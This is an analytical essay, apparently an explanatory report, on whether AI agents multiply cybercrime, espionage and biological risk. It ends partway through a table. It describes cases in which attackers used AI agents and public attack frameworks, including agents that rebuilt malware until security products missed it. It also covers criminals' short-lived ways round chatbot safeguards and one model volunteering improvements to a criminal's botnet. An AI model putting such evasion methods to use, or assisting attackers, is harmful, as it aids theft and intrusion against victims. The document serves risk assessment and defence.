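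The human experts assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. The work was slow because each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human experts but often much lower estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers. The human experts' estimates implied a far larger increase in total risk, in some comparisons more than ten times larger.

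In the models, AI increased expected losses in most scenarios, and phishing by amateurs had one of the largest increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest contributor, which counts somewhat against the idea that leverage is the main danger. The simulated experts' reasons included the greater risk of detection and a shortage of supporting infrastructure. The evidence is weak, though, because the simulated experts tended to underestimate quantities of this kind. The researchers called their results illustrative and warned against using them directly for decisions.

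*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) updated the approach in July 2026. It replaced Cybench, one of the original tests, with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, because leading models now solved about 93 per cent of Cybench. No model released before 2026 had completed the simulated attack. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

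Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI. They calculated that, to keep the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, its developer would have to limit attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5 per cent of what public access would allow. That implies added harm of around $67 billion a year with full public access. But the starting estimate has a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, which alone would put the added harm between about $13 billion and $130 billion. The researchers make clear that the remaining inputs are their own assumptions. The calculation is much less useful as a forecast than as a guide to what to measure next, especially how well restrictions on access work.

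A narrower model avoids some of these problems by covering only one capability. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) examines programs that spread between machines on their own and destroy data, as NotPetya did in 2017. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the rare kind of exploit such a worm needs. According to GovAI, the research organisation that published the work, the median estimate of expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, and the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

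The survey was a small pilot, and its results depend on a capability that attackers may not have. The results also concern a danger that leverage would barely measure. A worm spreads by itself, so someone who only ever releases one can cause more damage than a thief who quadruples her output.

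## Whether the gains build on themselves

A worm keeps growing because every machine it infects goes on to infect others. Proponents argue in premise 4 that human operators benefit from a slower version of this growth, because the passwords, code and notes from one operation make the next more productive, and the next yields still more of them. If this is true, a modest monthly gain from AI could become a very large one within a few years; otherwise, the gain levels off.

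### What counts as compounding

Growth compounds only if earlier operations raise the rate of later gains, and misuse can increase in other ways that look much the same from outside. The Larkfield thief might make a one-time jump by adopting agents, going from one theft a month to five and staying at five. Her collection of passwords might grow steadily, by the same number every month however many she already has. Or a developer might release a better model that helps everyone who uses it, including people with no experience of theft. Comparing her with a newcomer who has the same model could rule out that last explanation. If the newcomer does just as well, the thief's earlier operations contributed nothing to her gains.

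A simple model makes the differences clearer. Let S be an operator's stock of usable tools, access and knowledge. Each month, reuse enlarges the stock by a fraction g, while patches, bans and detection shrink it by a fraction d. After t months,

S(t) = S(0) × (1 + g − d)^t

The numbers below are illustrative, since none of the published cases gives a value for g or d.

| Pattern | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
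|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump (the stock doubles, then holds) | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Steady accumulation (20 new units a month, d = 15%) | 100 | 121 | 129 | 133 |
| Compounding (g = 20%, d = 15%) | 100 | 134 | 180 | 323 |
| Same reuse, heavier losses (g = 20%, d = 25%) | 100 | 74 | 54 | 29 |

Steady accumulation and compounding both start with a net gain of five units in the first month. Accumulation then levels off at about 133 units, where the operator loses as much each month as she adds. Compounding gives her about 1.8 times her original stock after a year. If she loses 25 per cent a month instead of 15, with the same rate of reuse, she ends the year with about 0.54 times her original stock. Defenders can therefore shrink her stock without preventing reuse, as long as she loses more each month than reuse adds.

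A monthly gain that rises with the stock would be better evidence of compounding than a year of rising totals. In the third row, the gain rises from 5 units in the first month to nearly 9 in the twelfth. Rising totals alone would not prove compounding, because the one-time jump still has the higher total after a year.

The model makes two simplifications. It treats the stock as if all of it lost value at the same rate, although a stolen login session may be worthless within days and notes on how a type of network is laid out may stay useful for years. It also holds g constant, although g must eventually fall because targets are finite and an operator who has robbed the easiest firms has to move on to harder ones. The stock stops growing once g falls to d. Compounding could therefore only be temporary, though at the rates in the third row, two years of it would more than triple the stock.

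### Stored notes and tools

The espionage group GTG-10007 kept its target lists, passwords and instructions between sessions and used each round of reconnaissance to expand the next, so its gains could have compounded. But Anthropic gives only one month's count of possible zero-days from the group's work on network devices. Without a second month's count to compare, it is unclear whether the accumulated notes made the search more productive.

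The security company Trend Micro describes a case in which stored material mainly protected an operator from losses. Its researchers obtained 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking criminal who worked alone with Gemini's command-line tool. He used AI to crack passwords, break into online shops and plan a telephone fraud against elderly people in the United States and Canada. He also ran a botnet and moved its live control system in six minutes by telling the model in plain Russian what he wanted. The model designed the new system, wrote the code, installed it and fixed the errors.

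Three text files totaling about 5 kilobytes contain everything needed to recreate the control system, so seizing his servers would do little damage to his operation. Trend Micro still considers takedowns effective, but less so when attackers can rebuild faster than defenders respond. In the model's terms, his files lower d but don't raise g, because after six minutes he had the same botnet in a different place. The AI also proposed improvements 59 times without being asked. Improvements could raise g, but these came from a commercial AI model that other customers could use too, so they are not clearly a product of his earlier crimes.

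The material that propagandists reuse changes even less. In several influence operations, Anthropic found files of political doctrine that the operators had used almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. One operator was preparing a course to teach the workflow to others. Reusing the files saves work in every session, but if the files never change, the savings per session don't grow.

### Stolen access

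Stolen access is the gain most likely to build on itself, because break-ins both require access and produce it. The ShinyHunters affiliate frkoo got the passwords and keys for most of his confirmed break-ins from two automated searches, one of Android apps and one that collected developers' access tokens. Once inside an organisation, the affiliates used one working credential to find others. They also stole keys to AI services, which they could sell or use for further attacks.

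Such a loop grows if each break-in provides the access for more than one further break-in on average, and shrinks if it provides the access for fewer. For example, if ten break-ins yield the access for twelve more, the number rises each round. The average would be very high if the thieves managed to use the tokens stolen from more than 40 organisations.

Anthropic documents one case in which the gains from one attack fed further attacks. During the three weeks in which affiliates used a victim's AI key, they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity company and continued to attack a nonprofit they had already breached. Anthropic doesn't say whether the retail chain supplied another key that powered another attack. There is even less evidence of money going back into operations. One attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws,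 of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had broken into and extorted. Payments of that size would buy plenty of computing, but nobody has traced what he did with them.

Stolen access also stops working quickly as victims change passwords and providers cancel keys. The affiliates responded by creating new credentials inside victims' systems, so that their access would outlast a password change. The supply is limited too, because a second search of the apps that frkoo searched would find only what developers had exposed since the first.

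### Public agent frameworks

GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group of 2025, had to build its own scaffold, but attackers can now download one. PentAGI and similar programs, which are meant for penetration testing, coordinate agents through the stages of an attack. Anthropic found that the criminal GTG-50020 and the hacktivist GTG-50029 had used such public frameworks, and that several operations in its September report ran on them or on modified versions.

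They seem to have spread quickly after that. Google's September report described the more advanced attackers as only beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. By 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was advising on how to recover from intrusions that used ARTEX and similar frameworks. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both state-backed groups and criminals were adopting multi-agent frameworks by mid-November. On 1 December, CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which reports that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving five named frameworks and others like them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

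*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. "Numerous" is too vague to compare with an earlier month. The article also lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, among others, but their timing alone does not connect them with the frameworks.

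Fast adoption does not by itself make the gains compound. Each attacker who downloads a framework gains capability once, and the total stops rising when everyone who wants a framework has one. The gains would compound if attackers used what they learned from their operations to improve the public version, giving the next attacker a better starting point. Some have evidently modified the frameworks for their own use, but Anthropic does not report that they shared the changes, and criminals have an obvious reason not to. If 200 of them run the same program against the same exposed servers, they will find many of the same weaknesses and compete for the same victims, a form of the market saturation that already limits cybercrime.

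Defenders can also run a public framework against their own networks before an attacker does, and study the traces it leaves. Zorz (2026) writes in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that attackers who use these frameworks trade stealth for speed, which ought to make them easier to detect. CISA says the frameworks let attackers reach more organisations and try more routes, but have not changed their tactics or the flaws they exploit. The agency therefore recommends familiar measures, such as installing patches promptly and taking systems off the public internet. A single such measure can protect against every user of a framework.

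### Malware that agents rebuild

A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006, automated its response to detection. Security products detect much malicious software by features found in earlier malware, so spies used to have to spend time and money replacing a tool once defenders could recognise it. GTG-20006 gave this work to AI agents. Some checked whether security products had flagged the group's malware, and others changed and rebuilt any flagged malware until the products no longer detected it.

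The group's methods and targets match those of Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, as Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) notes. One member was a Russian speaker who called himself JackPoterz. The main targets were Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, along with makers of military drones. The group used AI to:

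- copy entire mailboxes from at least two manufacturers of drone parts, and steal the complete development software for a drone's vision system, which it then spent several days taking apart to learn the design and the suppliers;
- take mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute;
- break into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirect guests to servers that offered malware, with particular interest in people connected with Ukraine;
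- take over WhatsApp accounts, with at least two former senior Ukrainian officials among the targets;
- steal more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, with registry data on more than half a million companies.

Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted in its planning, reconnaissance or live operations. Some of them may not have been breached, although CyberScoop writes that the campaign "hit" more than 20 government and defence organisations. People still made every decision about whom to target, and otherwise stepped in mainly to refine the written instructions that the agents followed.

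The case is a strong example of AI labour but much weaker evidence of compounding. Anthropic describes what the rebuilding agents were designed to do and writes that capable attackers can now close the loop "at least in theory". It gives no start or end date for the loop, no number of rebuilds and no time per rebuild. The dates in its report are when it disrupted the operations, so they do not show how long any of them had been running.

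The closest thing to an outside measurement comes from ReversingLabs, which sells malware analysis. Within 25 days it received five builds of a small program the group uses to fetch the rest of its malware. Each build had a different hash, a fingerprint that changes whenever a file changes at all. But a comparison of the code sorted the five into only two variants, so most of the changes must have been fairly small. ReversingLabs says it cannot tell from its data whether AI made the changes. The 25 days also cover only when these samples reached the company, which may have missed other builds.

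GTG-20006's five builds in 25 days average one every five or six days, a pace comparable to what a different Russian espionage group, COLDRIVER, had already achieved. Shields (2025) of Google reports that COLDRIVER began using new malware families five days after researchers exposed its malware in May 2025. An entirely new family usually takes more work than a new build, although COLDRIVER may have already been developing the replacements. The published timings do not show that GTG-20006 recovered faster than a group could without AI agents, though it may well have needed less human work to recover.

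Even a fast rebuilding loop would mostly restore what the group had lost. In the model it lowers d, which can matter a great deal. If d falls from 25 to 15 per cent, the stock grows, as in the second-to-last row of the table, instead of shrinking, as in the last row. But the growth would still have to come from reuse elsewhere in the operation. The rebuilding itself would compound only if the agents learned from each detection, so that the next time they needed fewer attempts or lasted longer undetected, and Anthropic does not report any such learning.

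Defenders learn as well. A new build of the malware will not match a list of known fingerprints, but it still has to steal passwords or contact its owners, and security products can look for that behaviour. ReversingLabs says it had identified and classified the malware weeks before Anthropic published its report. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the agents had not hidden the malware from everyone.

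### Reliability over long chains

Small improvements in a model can produce a sudden rise in completed attacks even if the gains don't build on themselves, because the chances of success at each step multiply. If each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | Over 10 steps | Over 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
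| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

Improving an agent's success rate per step from 95 to 99 per cent raises its chance of finishing a 30-step job from about one in five to about three in four. Suppose the thief will let an agent work unsupervised only if it finishes at least half its jobs. For 30-step jobs, it then needs a success rate of 97.7 per cent per step. A small improvement that takes it past that level lets her start several jobs and leave them running overnight.

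Independence is a strong assumption, partly because targets differ. If half of them allow 99 per cent success per step and half allow only 91, the average is still 95, but the agent completes about 40 per cent of its 30-step attacks rather than 21, nearly all of them against the weaker half. Agents can also recover from errors. Suppose an agent with 95 per cent success per step notices four in five of its failures and retries those steps once, with the same chance of success. Its effective success rate rises to 98.8 per cent per step, and it completes about 70 per cent of 30-step attacks. Recovery does not help with errors that an agent fails to notice, such as the invented findings that hampered GTG-1002, or with a mistake that alerts the defenders and ends the attack.

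The best-known test of such chains is the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack, which Anterola and colleagues used in their risk estimates. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, GPT-5.5's two completions in ten attempts would correspond to about 95.1 per cent success per step, and Claude Mythos Preview's six to about 98.4 per cent, a difference that would be easy to overlook in a test of single steps. Each model made only ten attempts, so chance could account for much of the gap between them. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the change since 2025, when no model could complete the attack. A real network may also have staff who notice an intruder partway through.

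Evaluators often express the same progress as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This measure can grow quickly because a small gain in reliability at each step lets an agent complete many more steps. At 95 per cent reliability per step, an agent has an even chance of completing about 13 steps in a row, and at 99 per cent about 69. If each step would take a person ten minutes, the horizon rises from a little over two hours to more than eleven. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, so if developers keep halving it at a steady pace, the horizon grows exponentially.

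Attackers do benefit from that growth, but it comes from the companies that train the models. An attacker with no past operations benefits on the same day as one with a hundred, and so do defenders who can use the same model. The growth therefore supports the view that the threat will keep increasing, but not premise 4. That premise remains unproven on present evidence, because the documented loops mostly reduce losses or complete only one cycle before the published account ends.

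Real compounding might come through reliability. If an operator's notes from earlier attacks raised her agents' success from 95 to 96 per cent per step, they would complete 29 per cent of 30-step attacks instead of 21, over a third more, and each extra success could add to the notes. A researcher could test for this by giving the same model the same simulated attacks, once with no notes and once with notes from ten earlier rounds, and then checking whether the advantage was still growing after twenty rounds.

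## What stands between capability and harm

An operator still has to turn her agents' work into a completed crime, however reliable the agents become. The proponents accept that deployment friction slows or stops many attempts, but claim in premise 5 that it does not cancel the gains from AI. Whether they are right depends on what causes the friction, because better models remove some causes and hardly affect others.

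| Cause of friction | How it might affect the Larkfield theft | What better models change |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and set-up | The thief cannot get her agents' software running | A great deal |
| Unreliable output | The agents report a customer database that does not exist | A good deal, though she still has to check |
| Cashing out | Nobody will pay for a list of delivery addresses | Little, apart from sorting the data |
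| Trust and recruitment | Her buyer may be a swindler or a police officer | She needs fewer accomplices, but buyers are as risky as before |
| Physical materials and hands-on know-how | None, since the theft is digital | Nothing about materials, something about know-how |
| Bans and policing | The AI provider closes her account, or police trace the payment | She can hide better, but police can still arrest her |
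| Lack of need | A reused password already gets her in | Nothing, unless a new method becomes easier than the old one |

Some of these obstacles add time or expense to each crime, while others limit the total gain. If the thief has to spend an hour checking each theft, she can still steal more by working longer. But if she can find buyers for only three databases a month and her agents steal 30, she cannot sell the other 27.

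Better models help attackers most by making up for missing skill and by producing more reliable output. One criminal moved his botnet in six minutes by describing what he wanted in plain Russian, and did not have to configure a server himself. Skill still matters for judging the result, which is probably one reason Cisco's Talos group found that experienced attackers get more out of AI.

Cashing out is harder to automate because somebody else has to pay, though AI may help with the preparation. In March 2026 a forum member called Snow announced Leak Bazaar, a marketplace for stolen company data. According to *AI in the underground*, a review of criminal forums by researchers at the security company Sophos, the service supposedly uses machine learning to discard useless system files and divide large hauls into segments that buyers want. Sophos did not verify the claim. If it is true, the service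 saves sellers many hours of sorting, but they still have to find buyers.

Snow could launch such a service because he had earned other forum members' trust with more than 400 posts over four years. A chatbot could write 400 posts in an afternoon, but forum members have noticed people trying to build a reputation this way and ridicule them for it. An operator with good agents needs fewer partners who might cheat or inform on her. She still has to deal with strangers when she buys stolen access or sells data, and they may cheat her, as GTG-50021 did when it stole its customers' AI credentials.

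Bans and policing do not weaken as models improve, though an operator can escape a provider's bans by running an open-weight model. Police can still trace the money or seize the operator's computers.

### Three years of forum posts

The fullest evidence of the friction ordinary criminals face comes from a study that Hughes and colleagues published in March 2026. They searched CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of underground forum posts, for words connected with AI. They kept 97,895 threads that began between 1 November 2022, the start of the month in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. That number overstates how much criminals discussed AI, because the search words included "model" and "prompt", which have other uses.

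The researchers used software to sort the threads into topics, and two of them read a sample of 3,203 threads. They chose 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and a small open-weight model selected the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding or hacking. About four in five of the model's selections were relevant, but it nearly always failed to identify a thread's specific subject, so the researchers ignored its more detailed labels. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

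They compared their findings with two imagined futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a Japanese science fiction series, agents become a "crime-gang-in-a-box". One person can do what now takes a chain of specialists who sell services to one another, and the whole criminal economy reorganises around the new tools. The milder one is "Vibercrime", named after "vibe coding", which means asking a chatbot for software without paying much attention to how it works. In that future, criminals write code faster and perhaps more novices join in, but the business stays much the same.

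Hughes and colleagues use a six-stage model from earlier research by Anderson and others to explain why an invention spreads among criminals or doesn't. Their findings about AI fit the model roughly as follows.

| Stage | Meaning | What the forums showed |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Something makes the new method possible | Cheap chatbots and coding assistants |
| Barriers to entry | Newcomers need skill or resources | Novices got little use from AI |
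| Pathways to scale | People compete to find a way to grow | Mass-produced web pages, e-books and fake profiles |
| Bottlenecks | Something slows the growth | Editing the output and keeping accounts from being banned |
| Weak or frustrated defenders | Nobody manages to stop it | Safeguards and detection still worked fairly well |
| Saturation | Too many people compete for the same money | Falling returns from spam and romance fraud |

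Most of the experiments stalled in the middle stages. Forum members were excited about "dark AI", meaning chatbots sold as free of safeguards, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. People who could already program found ordinary chatbots useful for routine code, often in their legitimate jobs. Beginners could not tell which part of a broken program to fix, and ready-made criminal scripts served them better. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw, and no market for agents to do the dull work of running a criminal business, such as setting up servers, managing botnets or cashing out.

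AI did change trades that already depended on volume. People who fill websites with text to earn advertising money used it to produce more pages because their income per page was falling. That income fell partly because Google's AI summaries kept readers from clicking through to the sites. Some romance fraudsters complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots instead. In these cases AI increased the supply of fraud and reduced what each attempt earned.

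Safeguards also had more effect than the researchers expected. From late 2024, users complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Determined people still got through, but nobody could build a large, stable business on such unreliable methods. Hughes and colleagues conclude that even "Vibercrime" may exaggerate the disruption so far, and their main advice to governments and industry is "don't panic".

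The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it misses states, invitation-only groups, and people who work alone and tell nobody. These include most of the operators in Anthropic's and Google's most serious cases. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if AI brought real gains, someone would have started selling the tools or the know-how on the forums. That inference is reasonable because almost everything in this trade is for sale, but it is weaker for methods that lose their value when others copy them. A fraudster they quote said in 2023 that the few who succeed want no attention, while the unsuccessful become gurus.

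The bigger limitation is the age of the data. They cover 37 months, and for most of that time criminals had chatbots rather than agents that could work for hours. Anthropic noticed the espionage group GTG-1002 only three months before the data end, and the public attack frameworks that worried CISA became common almost a year after that. The authors acknowledge that 2026 might bring a major change.

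The market that Hughes and colleagues could not find appears to be starting to form. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more forum posts offering to hire or partner with people who can put AI to criminal use, and recruiters who used to advertise for programmers now also want "prompt engineers". This demand also confirms that a lack of skill was holding people back, since people don't hire specialists for work they can easily do themselves. Sophos also found plenty of continuing scepticism, and sellers who attach the word "AI" to old products. The Hughes study is therefore good evidence that chatbots did little for low-level cybercrime up to the end of 2025, but poor evidence about what agents do for skilled operators now.

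### Whether attackers need new flaws

In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Joshua Saxe argues that most attackers do not need new software flaws. He was responding to the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, when many commentators assumed that rapid growth in AI's ability to find flaws would bring equally rapid growth in attacks. According to Saxe, attackers start from a goal and take the easiest route to it that their circumstances allow. Most can already get what they want through simple phishing, passwords stolen elsewhere or publicly known flaws, so a model that finds many new ones will not produce a matching surge in attacks.

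Commentators predicted a flood of deceptive messages from fluent chatbots, telephone scams from voice models, and misinformation from deepfakes. Saxe thinks these predictions came true only in part. The tools are now almost free and need no special skill, yet attackers adopted them gradually. He expects attackers to adopt AI flaw-finding gradually too, because using a new exploit against a real organisation takes more skill and equipment than sending better phishing messages.

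Saxe's first premise, that attackers take the easiest route, is plausible and fits the published cases, many of which began with a stolen password. But which route is easiest depends on prices and defences. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost a few hundred dollars per finding. If such searches become cheaper while more organisations install fixes promptly and stop relying on passwords, newly discovered flaws could become the easiest way in, and attackers who always take the easiest route would quickly switch to them. The premise is therefore a reason to expect little change only while the old methods stay easy.

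The second premise, that most attackers can already achieve their goals, is true of many criminals but less true of spies. A thief can choose the firm with the worst security, whereas a spy who wants one ministry's documents has to get into that ministry. GTG-10007 presumably had agents searching security products for flaws because stolen passwords did not give it access to every system it wanted. Saxe allows for such cases, since he recommends asking which groups of attackers Mythos would help and how much more they could then accomplish.

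Attackers who can already reach their goals may still have a use for more capability. Someone who robs one firm a month with stolen passwords does not need new flaws, but he would probably rob five if he had the time. The affiliates of ShinyHunters, who got in with stolen tokens, used agents to scale up in this way. Cheap labour makes the old methods more productive, so even if Saxe is right about flaws, each operator may be able to do more than before.

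Saxe's historical comparisons are the weakest part of his argument. A commenter on the essay disputes the fraud example, noting that losses reported to the FBI rose about fivefold between 2020 and 2025, although that total does not separate AI's contribution from other causes. Saxe describes attackers' adoption of AI as a slowly rising exponential, which is a good reason to doubt a sudden surge in attacks, but exponential growth that starts slowly can still become large.

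### Slow firms and quick attackers

Economists and computer scientists who doubt that AI will transform the economy quickly also point to friction. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, for example, argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread through the economy over a long period, as earlier technologies did. Companies have to build products around a new model, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before the model raises output. Slow adoption by companies does not necessarily mean that AI crime will spread slowly.

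Kapoor and Narayanan reject that conclusion. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse is separate from their argument about jobs, and it depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how well society can withstand attacks.

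A thief can start using an agent sooner than the company she targets. Suppose Larkfield Parcels wants an agent to answer customers' complaints. Its lawyers have to check what happens to personal data, its technicians have to connect the agent to a fifteen-year-old order system, and its managers have to decide who is responsible for a wrong refund. The thief needs only an account and can set up her agent in an afternoon. She has no lawyers to consult, and Larkfield bears the loss if her agent damages a database.

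She can also tolerate far more failure. The firm would abandon an agent that mishandled 19 complaints out of 20. The Taiwanese operator's twelve agents got into or took data from no more than about one target in twenty, and he still got data from several organisations. His failed attempts used some computing time, whereas a company's failures lead to refunds and lost customers. Unreliable output therefore delays firms much more than attackers, at least until a failed attack alerts someone who can stop it.

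Statistics on how few companies have reorganised their work around AI are of little use for judging attackers. They are relevant to defenders, because most defenders are companies or public bodies. A hospital might need six months to approve a security product, while the people attacking it face no such delay. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the transition to be rough for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, though they note that defenders eventually benefited greatly from earlier automated tools for finding flaws. Slow adoption could therefore leave employers exposed to attack, even though it protects their workers from sudden job losses.

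Some of the friction found in firms also affects criminal groups that operate like firms. Hughes and colleagues describe cybercrime groups as small technology start-ups, with staff, customers and administration. If such a group earns a steady income from methods its staff understand, retraining them takes time and may interrupt that income. In some respects these groups are worse off than legal start-ups, since they cannot raise money from investors or enforce a contract in court. Larger fraud operations and state agencies also have managers to persuade and rules to follow. Even so, Anthropic found Chinese and Russian espionage groups using AI agents, so bureaucracy has evidently not stopped every state from adopting them.

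The exemption from slow adoption is therefore strongest for a small group or a single person whose whole operation is digital, and much weaker for physical attacks. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, a biological attack also requires materials, specialised equipment and the practical know-how to use them. A lone attacker cannot get these any faster than anyone else.

### Novices in a laboratory

AI models did well on written tests of biology before anyone knew whether they could help a beginner with laboratory work. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models also raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to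 over 17 per cent.

Such tests measure knowledge and planning. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks the new model from the developer Reflection among the best on a test of practical virology, but adds that the test does not assess whether anyone could carry out the work in a laboratory.

Active Site, a research group, tested this directly in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the result. The group recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in the methods.

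The participants attempted five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
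| What the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What outside forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The groups differed by one person on the main measure, which is no evidence that AI made people worse and only weak evidence that it did not help. So few people finished in either group that the researchers calculated the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

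Other measures favoured the AI group somewhat more. For each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step, and its members grew cells successfully about six days sooner. But the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, which is hard to convey in text.

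The trial removed several difficulties that a real attacker would face. The participants had a stocked laboratory, worked with the developers' safety filters switched off, and did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into a complete project. Almost everyone still failed, which suggests that the practical obstacles for a beginner were large in 2025. But the participants had about 156 hours each and could not study at home or ask a person for help. An attacker might spend a year on the work, or already be a trained biologist.

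The trial's own records pose the most serious challenge to the reassuring reading. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17, a computational problem rather than a manual one.

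The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct pieces. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong. The notebooks showed that 27 people in the AI group used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more chose a method that could not work. That left 29 people with any chance of success at the bench, of whom 12 (41 per cent) succeeded.

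That higher figure may be inflated, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the hands-on work. Even so, it shifts much of the blame from the novices' clumsiness to the models' bad advice. Better models would not make novices less clumsy, but developers are improving the advice. The researchers report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They have not shown that novices who follow the improved advice succeed more often, and nobody appears to have published a trial of comparable size with 2026 models.

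The UK AI Security Institute reached a more worrying conclusion than Active Site in 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports the institute's finding that beginners can manage difficult laboratory work when they can consult a model. People without expertise were also almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. These findings are compatible with Active Site's result, because writing a plan is closer to the desk tasks on which AI helps beginners a great deal, and we cannot tell from the statement that novices can succeed how many did, or how many would have succeeded without AI.

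### What hands, robots and materials still decide

Biosecurity researchers Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026) that people reassured by the difficulty of laboratory work misunderstand it. They divide practical know-how by how long it takes to learn. Basic techniques such as measuring liquids take days with supervision and weeks without. Running a whole procedure in order takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which thousands of students learn every year.

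Active Site's results support part of this. More than half of the group without AI grew cells, which experts had expected to be harder without a teacher. Few participants completed the full sequence, but this does not refute the rest, because eight weeks is at the short end of the range Jia and colleagues give for learning to run a whole procedure. However, their argument depends heavily on the claim that the simplest dangerous route needs no expert judgement, and the trial could not test that because it used a harmless virus and gave participants a ready supply of materials.

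Automation could reduce the need for people to do laboratory work by hand. In an experiment described in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot and corrected errors in the code, after which the robot assembled DNA correctly in all three runs. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have gone further with AutoDNA, a laboratory where agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) points out that people still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and repaired some breakdowns. Users of such a laboratory need less skill, but its owner could ask what they are making.

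Judgement remains a weakness too. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next experiment. With one try per task, the best two agents met about 41 per cent of the criteria for a good choice. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it. This failure may disappear as models improve.

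A better model will not supply the cells, DNA or equipment. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* overestimated AI's effect in Active Site's trial. They expected that if a future trial found a fivefold gain from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. They seem to have thought that the need for materials and other obstacles outside the laboratory would offset much of the gain, but a doubled chance of such an outbreak would still be grave.

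## What the record of harm shows

Outbreaks caused by people are so rare that nobody could detect AI's effect in yearly totals. Fraud and computer crime are common enough that their yearly totals should depart from earlier trends if AI has greatly increased what criminals can do and friction has not cancelled the gain.

| What to look for | If AI has multiplied harm | If friction has absorbed most of the gain |
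|---|---|---|
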